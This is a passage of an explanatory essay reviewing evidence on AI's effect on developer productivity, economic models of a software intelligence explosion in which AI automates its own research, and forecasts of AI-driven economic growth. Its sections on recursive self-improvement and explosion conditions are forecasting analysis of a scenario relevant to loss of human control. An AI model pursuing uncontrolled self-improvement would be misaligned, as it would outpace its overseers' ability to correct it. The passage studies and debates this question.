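The evaluation organisation METR ran the trial that sceptics cite most, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

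METR's result applies to a setting where AI had little to add. The developers knew their code very well, the projects had high standards, and the tools were those of early 2025. Other trials had found gains with even simpler tools. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three randomised experiments with 4,867 developers, some of whom received an assistant that suggests the next piece of code. Those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most. The finding from METR's trial that has held up best is the gap between how much faster developers felt and how fast they were.

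METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated in a February update that AI now cut task time by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for newcomers. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, and both are probably too low. Many developers refused to join because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, so the trial missed much of the work where AI helps most. One developer compared working without AI to walking across the city after getting used to taking an Uber.

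By 2026 it had become hard to find a group willing to go without AI, so METR compared one model with another in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot on a task that a computer can score, so it probably shows a larger gain than most research would. The figure also excludes any gain that Opus 4.6 already provided over working without AI.

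Surveys cover more kinds of work but rely on people's own estimates. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question about value. Part of the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with, such as making an attractive display of their data. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

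OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, six people with agents produce at least as much as ten without, or 1.67 times as much per person. The implied gain is smaller if team members partly duplicate one another's work. At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates from this that each researcher is more than twice as productive, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that informal staff polls at Anthropic gave estimates of the gain as high as 12 times, but that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence.

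Most of these figures fit a gain of between 1.5 and 2.5 times for heavy users in technical jobs. This is a large change in a little over a year, though far below the tenfold ceiling in the earlier example.

### From code to finished software

Faster programmers do not automatically produce much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share their work. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

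| What developers produce | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Proposals to add changes to a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. A value below 1 means that each is worth more when the other is plentiful. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, 0.25 corresponds to a θ of −3, a tighter bottleneck than the −1 he assumes. Perfecting one of two equally important tasks would then add at most 26% to total output, instead of doubling it as under Jones's assumption.

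The count of releases may understate the gain, since some releases contain more improvements than others. But Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found that the rate at which teams completed planned tasks and features did not change significantly after their companies introduced AI agents. Their study used software records from more than 700 companies, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Lines of code rose by 30% and proposed changes by 23%, but each proposed change took 49% longer to get into the product, even though 14% more employees were reviewing code.

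A queue's average length equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. With 23% more proposals and a 49% longer wait, about 83% more proposals would be waiting at any one time (1.23 × 1.49 = 1.83). This resembles the growing backlog of untested hypotheses among scientists, except that the proposals wait for colleagues instead of experiments.

More's prediction that institutions would slow the gains has held up well in this industry, at least with the tools in use up to early 2026. However, the human share of the work can change. AI already wrote 23% of review comments in Chen and Stratton's sample. If companies come to trust AI reviews, part of the bottleneck could disappear without new buildings or machines.

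### Paid projects without reorganisation

The Remote Labor Index tests the idea that an AI worker could be used without reorganisation. It gives AI agents complete freelance projects, from architecture and animation to data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Its predecessor Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

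A client still has to find out which projects the AI did well. Suppose a project takes a professional 20 hours, checking the AI's attempt takes 2 hours, and a person redoes every failed project from scratch.

| AI's success rate | Human hours per project | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 21.5 | 0.9 times |
| 41.3% | 13.7 | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 4 | 5 times |
| 100% | 2 | 10 times |

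At a 2.5% success rate, using the AI wastes time. Raising the rate to 41.3% is a large improvement in capability but speeds up human work only 1.5-fold. Going from 90% to 100% then doubles the speed, after which humans spend time only on checking. If clients trusted a perfect AI enough to check only one project in ten, the speed-up would reach 100-fold. Productivity can therefore grow slowly and then accelerate suddenly, even if AI improves steadily.

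Freelance projects are easier to hand over to AI than most jobs, because the client has already written down what to deliver. Ordinary employees have to work out what their colleagues need and keep track of work that changes from week to week. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In late 2026, the evidence did not yet support the reply that adopting AI requires little reorganisation for such jobs.

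### How to tell whether people are the bottleneck

A long queue for human review may mean that people are the bottleneck, but it could also mean that AI is producing a lot of work that isn't worth reviewing. A company could test which explanation is right by giving some randomly chosen teams a better AI, others more reviewing time, and others both. If people are the bottleneck, the better AI alone would lead to more drafts but hardly any more finished work, while the extra reviewing time would lead to much more finished work.

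With an elasticity of 0.25, human effort could become the main limit on finished work. If AI output and human effort are equally important and start out balanced, then once AI output has grown tenfold, doubling it again raises finished work by only 0.03%, while 10% more human effort raises it by about 10%.

The company could also test whether human review is necessary by letting AI alone approve a random selection of low-risk changes. If those changes reached customers sooner without causing more faults, people were slowing things down out of habit or caution, and competition would probably remove the delay. If faults increased, the reviewers were doing something the AI could not yet do.

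Extra reviewers might make no difference either. Demirer and colleagues also found that in four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people had no more time and attention to give them.

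## When AI that improves AI produces accelerating progress

An AI company can put each new AI system straight to work on the next, whereas a new app needs people with time to use it. This loop could make one of More's surges faster, because better AI increases both the number of superintelligences and the size of their advantage. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, and more capable software lets each one do more.

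In 1998, More doubted that human-level AI would quickly build anything smarter, since people already had human-level minds and had not managed it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the best objection to come out of the symposium and tried to answer it in *Singularity Analysis* (1998). He admitted that More could be right, since all humans are about equally intelligent, which might mean that minds get stuck at roughly that level. But he thought brains were a poor guide because people can't rewire them, whereas an AI could inspect its own code, work out how its parts fit together and write better ones. Yudkowsky expected AI to stall until it understood its own design, then jump sharply past the human level.

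AI did not develop quite as either man expected. A modern model's abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers set during training, which neither people nor AI can read the way a programmer reads code. AI improves AI by helping with research, for example by writing the programs that train the next model. But human researchers did not need a full theory of intelligence to build systems that outperform them in much of mathematics, so More's original doubt is now much weaker. We still don't know whether each improvement in AI will speed up the next one enough to keep progress accelerating.

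### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research. If AI does all the research, then research effort is L = C × A, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. The ideas equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

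Doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows research down by a factor of 2^β. With C fixed, progress therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. If this acceleration sustains itself without growth in computer hardware or human staff, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

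Fully automating AI research is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Good wrote in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may not follow if ideas get harder to find or something else slows the feedback loop. With λ = 1 and the β of 3 that Jones reports for the American economy, r would be only a third, and each doubling of A would take four times as long as the one before.

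AI software seems to be a more favourable case. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

| Difficulty parameter (β) | r | Time taken by the first five doublings | Length of the sixth doubling | When A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 3.1 years | 10.1 months | Never |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.5 years | 6 months | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 years | 4.2 months | After 7.5 years |
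| 0.3 | 2 | 1.7 years | 2.1 months | After 2.7 years |

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. After 2.2 years, AI software is 32 times as good as at the start, compared with 21 times if the pace had stayed constant. Someone with noisy data could easily mistake this for a surge. But the first ten doublings take 3.7 years, and according to the equation, infinitely many more would follow in the next 3.7 years. In reality, the minimum generation time would prevent a Singularity in this strict sense, though progress could become extremely fast before reaching that limit.

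The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. Halving both exponents would leave r at 1.2, but each doubling would take only about 3% less time than the last.

### Why more AI researchers and better ones are both necessary

In this equation, better AI is equivalent to more AI. Tadepalli rejected that assumption, using the example of the first-year students who could never match Alec Radford. In Tadepalli's own model, AI research consists of many tasks, and extra progress on some can only partly make up for slow progress on others. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given stock of computers can do on those tasks. The sizes of the human staff and the stock of computers stay constant.

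For a company with 100 human researchers, Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks would give the following total research output.

| Amount of work the computers can do | AI can do 50% of the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| As much as 100 researchers | 2 times the original output | 2 times |
| As much as 10,000 researchers | 5.5 times | 68 times |

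In the top row, greater capability does not raise output, because the company would only spread the same amount of AI work over more tasks. In the left-hand column, greater efficiency does raise output, but even unlimited efficiency could not raise it above 5.9 times, because people would still have to do the other half of the tasks. The large gain comes from improving both capability and efficiency.

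A software intelligence explosion therefore has two conditions in this model:

- **Efficiency returns:** λη/β must exceed 1.
- **Capability returns:** λμ/((1 − σ)β) must exceed 1.

Here η is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency, μ is the percentage by which it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ is the elasticity between tasks. Whether growth eventually accelerates depends on the lower of the two returns, to efficiency and to capability. Efficiency corresponds roughly to More's number of superintelligences, and capability to part of their quality advantage, so neither of his variables could sustain an explosion alone.

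Nobody can observe these exponents directly, but Tadepalli estimates both from growth rates. AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, according to the average of four published estimates, and the research staff of leading AI companies has become about 2.4 times as large each year. Each doubling of research effort has therefore come with about 1.07 doublings of efficiency.

For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Most of the rest came from larger training runs, which a software intelligence explosion could not rely on. Judging by how long people took to complete METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After adjusting for how much the remaining human tasks slow down the rest, Tadepalli estimates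 the capability returns at 3.45.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of them. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in 7%.

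The 49% is the share of input combinations that produce an explosion when Tadepalli draws the inputs from ranges wide enough to cover the published evidence, not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share. The data also come from years when people did nearly all the research. The central estimate is so close to the threshold that a fall of about 6% in the efficiency returns would prevent an explosion.

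The result depends most on how fast AI is becoming more efficient, and estimates of that rate run from about 9% to more than threefold a year. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth exploded, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

The capability estimate is uncertain because it depends on how common very long tasks are, which Tadepalli infers from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks that took one to four hours would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks, so the time horizon may overstate how quickly AI is taking over research.

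The model could be too cautious in other ways. In the model, people always keep some of the tasks, however good AI becomes, so it can't describe fully automated research. If AI became far better than people at choosing which ideas to pursue, that would count only as greater efficiency at that one task. If such judgement could also make the rest of the research much more productive, the model would understate its effect.

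### Estimates of the returns to software research

Other researchers have estimated r without separating capability from efficiency. Tadepalli compares several of their results, including those from a study of chess programs by Ege Erdil and two colleagues and from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
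|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill warn that the available measures of research effort and progress are very imperfect, so they call for experiments. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed similar evidence in 2025, and Tadepalli lists their range as 1 to 4. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) lowers this to 0.5 to 2 to allow for limited experiments. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks there is about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would keep progress accelerating if people did nothing to slow it down. This is close to Tadepalli's 49%, but the agreement is largely a coincidence because Forethought's figure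 is a judgement about probability.

Davidson and Houlden give a more detailed forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with an r of 1.4 from computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because better training also makes models more capable, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Then they lower it to 3 because the supply of computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for new ideas suited to ever larger computers. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because ideas will probably be harder to find by 2030. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.

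The final figure depends at least as much on these adjustments as on the original measurement. A LessWrong reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worried that its formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Their simulation begins when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold, but because of duplicated work and limited experiments, they expect software to improve only about 8 times as fast at first. From then on, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and r itself falls to zero as software approaches its limits. They find:

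- about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year
- about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would happen within one year.

They also consider a thirtyfold acceleration sustained over a year very unlikely without a radically new approach to AI.

In the typical case, most of the acceleration comes from the initial jump. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, a constant eightfold speed-up would deliver four years of overall progress in one year, even if r were exactly 1. Three years of progress in one year could therefore come from the kind of one-time gain Hanson described in 1998. An r above 1 matters more for the chance of ten years of progress in one year.

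Three years of progress at recent rates would still be dramatic, since about that much time separates GPT-3.5 from o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. Davidson and Houlden also illustrate six years of progress, which might turn 30,000 expert-level AIs that think 30 times as fast as people into 30 million much more capable ones that think 120 times as fast. That would greatly increase both of More's variables without any new chips.

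### Limits on computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If a company's AI workforce grows a thousandfold but its stock of chips stays the same, most of the new ideas may have to wait to be tested. Tadepalli's model leaves this out. Counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort, at the growth rate Ho and Whitfill suggest, would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.8, and progress would slow down.

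How serious this is depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined researchers and computing power between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper in those years, while researchers' pay rose. If a company responds by buying far more computing power per employee, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other.

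When Whitfill and Wu measured raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing was 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace computing. But as AI models grow, testing an idea on a model of the latest size takes more computing power. When they counted the number of these large experiments instead, the elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

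If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion still only requires λ to exceed β. If it is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1 and give labour and computing power equal weight. Progress then accelerates only if half of λ exceeds β. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, halving λ would reduce r from 1.2 to 0.6, so progress would slow down instead of slowly accelerating.

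Whitfill and Wu's data are too weak to settle the matter. The dataset has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on how much computing power went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, the ratio a news site reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant over time, and the estimate near zero depends on that number.

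One reply to the objection is that AI researchers could learn the same things from smaller experiments. If a test on a model a thousandth of the usual size were just as informative, the company could run a thousand times as many tests. That huge gain would happen only once. To sustain an acceleration with a fixed stock of chips, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests, or at doing without tests. Here too, a quality advantage could shorten the wait.

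Some evidence also suggests that computing power is a looser limit than the estimate near zero implies. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in their computing power would slow their progress by 40%. If progress were proportional to the number of experiments, it would slow by 90%. But these were guesses about the researchers' present work, and an explosion would involve far more labour per chip than any company has tried.

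### The time it takes to retrain a model

Training a leading model takes about three months, and the next generation of AI researchers can't start work until it ends. According to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), this wait would delay an explosion but not prevent one.

Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before software research becomes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to become twice as fast, training also has to take half as long. One more doubling achieves this, because the company can then train an equally capable model with half the computing power. It therefore needs six doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

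This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. If AI research became fully automated while a training run still took 100 days, the delay would be much greater. In one of Forethought's simulations, retraining then increased the time until software became infinitely good from 5 months to 16. With 30-day runs, it roughly doubled the time. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to run its course in less than ten months unless training runs become shorter beforehand, or AI improves a great deal in ways that don't require retraining, such as better tools and lower running costs.

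Training time is therefore a stronger argument against change within days than against change within a year or two. The simulations reach infinity only because they let training runs become arbitrarily short. If training runs had a fixed minimum length, progress could still accelerate for several generations before reaching that limit.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that AI could become many times as intelligent as the smartest human within months or years. His paper "Against the singularity hypothesis", which Riley Harris has summarised, gives several reasons, including familiar ones such as bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

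Thorstad adds that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

This argument depends heavily on the scale of measurement, since steady gains on a logarithmic scale, such as chess ratings, are exponential on a linear one. Intelligence has no natural unit to settle which scale is right. An explosion depends on how much a better AI speeds up AI research, and a small gain in test scores could speed it up a lot or hardly at all.

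Thorstad argues more convincingly against extrapolation. Chalmers suggested that a designer who is more intelligent by some proportion can design systems that are better by at least that proportion, citing how far Alan Turing's design ability exceeded an ordinary person's. Even if this is true at some moments, sustained acceleration requires it to remain true over a very long series of improvements. Every estimate of r has the same problem, because researchers can measure r only over the progress AI has already made.

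A commenter under Harris's summary objected that standard growth models predict accelerating growth once AI can replace human researchers, even if ideas keep getting harder to find. Someone replied in the paper's defence that Thorstad never treated diminishing returns as decisive, but asked for a strong enough reason to think that AI would overcome them. He is right to ask, because a model that assumes r is above 1 can only show what would follow if that were true.

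Davidson and Houlden accept that acceleration must end, but disagree with Thorstad mainly about how much AI could improve first. They guess that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits, partly because people learn from far less experience than AI does and human learning is itself far from perfect. The higher figure is highly speculative. But a thousandfold improvement takes only about ten doublings, and r would not have to stay above 1 for long for those to happen quickly. Thorstad's objections are therefore strong evidence against a long explosion, but much weaker evidence against a short one.

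### Tests of automated AI research

AI can already do much of the programming in AI research. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported that most of the people he met at leading AI companies wrote their code entirely through AI, and that many also used it to test and check the code. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems. That is about the highest score possible given the errors in the test itself.

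Anthropic's figures, such as the eightfold rise in code merged by its contributors, mostly measure activity rather than progress. The company has also divided its research and development into 378 types of tasks and rated how far AI automates each one. But as Tadepalli notes, it publishes only overall shares, so outsiders can't use the list to track which tasks AI has taken over. Epoch AI has published a similar list of more than sixty tasks, with its own ratings from 0 to 5, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*.

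According to Cunningham and colleagues, *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. In 2026, AI still fell well short of that standard in tests of open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most benchmarks use narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. In July, Kirgis and colleagues instead gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

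This test was small and came before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, but it suggests that capability could be a bigger obstacle than Tadepalli's estimate implies. Open-ended research requires judgement about which ideas are worth an expensive test, and METR's tidy tasks hardly measure that judgement.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to picking apples, with AI able to reach only up to a certain height. It quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on an experiment in which agents tried to improve the training of a small model. The agents found real improvements by adjusting settings but were hesitant about open-ended ideas. If AI labour is cheap, AI will soon pick the apples within its reach, and progress will surge and then fade unless AI can reach higher.

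However, AI can quickly become able to solve harder problems. Cunningham and Shetty also quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had been very good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". Within months of their March article, AI had solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. AI may not improve as quickly at AI research, because experiments take longer and nobody can check whether a research direction is promising the way a computer checks a proof.

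Cunningham and colleagues have estimated how strong the loop is now. They measure AI capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9%, based on the gains that engineers at AI companies have reported since coding agents appeared.

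This is compatible with Tadepalli's finding that an explosion is plausible. The 9% describes how much AI helps now, when people still do much of the work, whereas Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over tasks at recent rates. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing power, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

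## When faster AI progress becomes faster growth of the whole economy

AI software could become a thousand times better without anyone building another house, hospital or power station. In 1998, More expected the physical economy to slow superintelligence down. Economists have since tried to estimate by how much, and their estimates differ enormously. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones, who proposed the ideas equation, and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti simulate the American economy under two sets of assumptions. Incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend under one set, and have already become infinite under the other.

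### How one human task can cap output

In "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest form of automation. Making almost anything takes many tasks, and machines do some while people do the rest. If production needs all of the tasks, the ones people do limit total output however good the machines become. A restaurant with robot cooks could prepare a million meals an evening, but if it has ten waiters and each can serve thirty tables, it can serve only three hundred tables.

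Slowly improving activities also hold back whole economies. As machines make some things cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on what machines can't do, and this lowers the average rate of improvement. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk from May, Jones (2026) says his pocket holds about 100 million times as many transistors as it would have in the early 1970s. Information technology still accounts for only a few per cent of American output, because its prices fell so fast.

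The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, determines how tightly the human tasks limit output. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and Jones and Tonetti call the scarce ones "weak links". They set σ at 0.3, which constrains output more tightly than the value of 0.61 in Tadepalli's model of AI research.

Weak links can also explain why a century of automation has not sped up growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) works through the model of Aghion and colleagues. In one example, σ is 0.5, machines are plentiful, and they take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. People then concentrate on fewer tasks, and output grows by a steady 2% a year for as long as automation continues at that rate.

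The next table shows the cap when σ is 0.3, assuming that people do every task at first, all tasks matter equally, and machines then produce unlimited amounts of whatever they take over.

| Share of tasks that machines take over | Rise in output if nobody changes jobs | Rise in output if freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
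| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

The right-hand column applies only if freed workers are as good at the remaining tasks as the people already doing them. A laid-off accountant can't start work as an electrician the next week, so an economy would start near the left-hand column and move toward the right-hand one as people retrained.

Jones and Tonetti's most striking figures come from the left-hand method. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, and unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer if σ were 0.5, and less if it were 0.3. In another of their scenarios, AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all paid work, roughly everything that people do at a computer. GDP rises by less than 20%, although this work accounts for a third of it. But if the freed workers all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the same formula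 would give a rise of about 48%, even with no new equipment.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the right-hand method with σ at 0.5 and finds that automating 90% of tasks raises output a hundredfold. So even if a few remaining human tasks cap output, the cap can be very high. How fast the economy grows on the way there depends on how long automation takes. A 27-fold rise in output means growth of 39% a year if it takes ten years, and about 7% if it takes fifty.

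### Jones and Tonetti's simulated growth paths

To measure the pace of past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several parts of the American economy and estimate how much of each one machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6% a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had done only the tasks they already did in 1950, business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth.

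Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people would be 0.1% a year instead of 3.6%.

In their simulations, automation speeds up research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across American business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In May, Jones raised the 2040 figure to 13%.

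The dates on the fast path need some care because the simulated economy starts out growing by 4.2% a year, about twice as fast as the real one. The length of the path is more informative. Even in an economy where every machine improves as computers do, the last human tasks take about forty years to disappear.

On the slow path, people could not tell from decades of ordinary growth whether an explosion was coming. Jones and Tonetti ran this path three times, first with machines eventually taking over every task, then with 3% of tasks staying human for ever, and finally with a case in between. In the first run, growth eventually becomes explosive, meaning that its rate rises without limit. In the second, growth falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. Yet the three runs are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

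Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to economists taking weak links far more seriously. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a good example of the optimists' reply, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person should arrive around 2030. Once people are no longer the weak links, the value of σ for human tasks hardly matters. Jones and Tonetti's automation data end in 2023 at the latest, so they would not show a break in the trend since then.

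The point about the data is fair, since AI agents did very little paid work before 2024. The forecast for robots is weaker because it extends METR's time horizon, which is measured on computer tasks, to work such as looking after a patient with dementia or wiring an old building. The time horizon is not evidence that mental and physical tasks follow similar curves, although they may well do so.

A lot could be changing even if GDP grew slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts Jones's conclusion about total output but notes that health gets little attention, though AI may greatly speed up health research. Weak links also delay harm less than they delay benefits. In the paper that goes with his talk, Jones points out that damage to a single link can do great harm, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system.

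### When machines make machines

Automating every task differs from automating 99% of them because if machines can do all the work, including building more machines, an economy can make its own workforce. Owners can then accumulate labour by reinvesting what they produce, as they already do with buildings and equipment.

Suppose equipment produces output worth its purchase price each year, its owners reinvest half of that output in more equipment, and 10% of the equipment wears out annually. The stock grows by 50% minus 10%, or 40% a year. If new equipment starts work at once, the stock doubles in about 1.7 years without any new invention.

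The result depends heavily on the numbers assumed, as the next table shows. The first row uses Jones and Tonetti's figures for the American economy, but assumes that machines do all the work.

| Yearly output from $1 of equipment | Share reinvested | Share that wears out | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 20% | 5% | 3% | 23 years |
| $0.40 | 50% | 5% | 15% | 4.6 years |
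| $1 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 6.9 years |
| $1 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 1.7 years |

Full automation therefore leads to fast growth only if the equipment pays for itself quickly and its owners reinvest a lot. If the equipment also improves, the growth rate climbs. When output per dollar of equipment rises 10% a year, the 40% growth rate in the last row becomes 45% after one year and about 71% after five. This growth is doubly exponential but stays finite. A Singularity in the strict sense would require the rate of improvement to keep rising too.

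Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap an artificial worker has to be for growth to be explosive in the loose sense, meaning above 30% a year. In their model, with no technological progress and a fifth of output reinvested, growth passes that mark if a machine that replaces a worker costs less than about $15,000. They also estimate that computing hardware as powerful as a human brain costs about $15,000, so the condition only just holds. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, and if the true figure were ten times higher, the condition would fail. The hardware estimate also leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial robot for spot welding cost around $100,000 in the mid-2010s. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years when they wrote.

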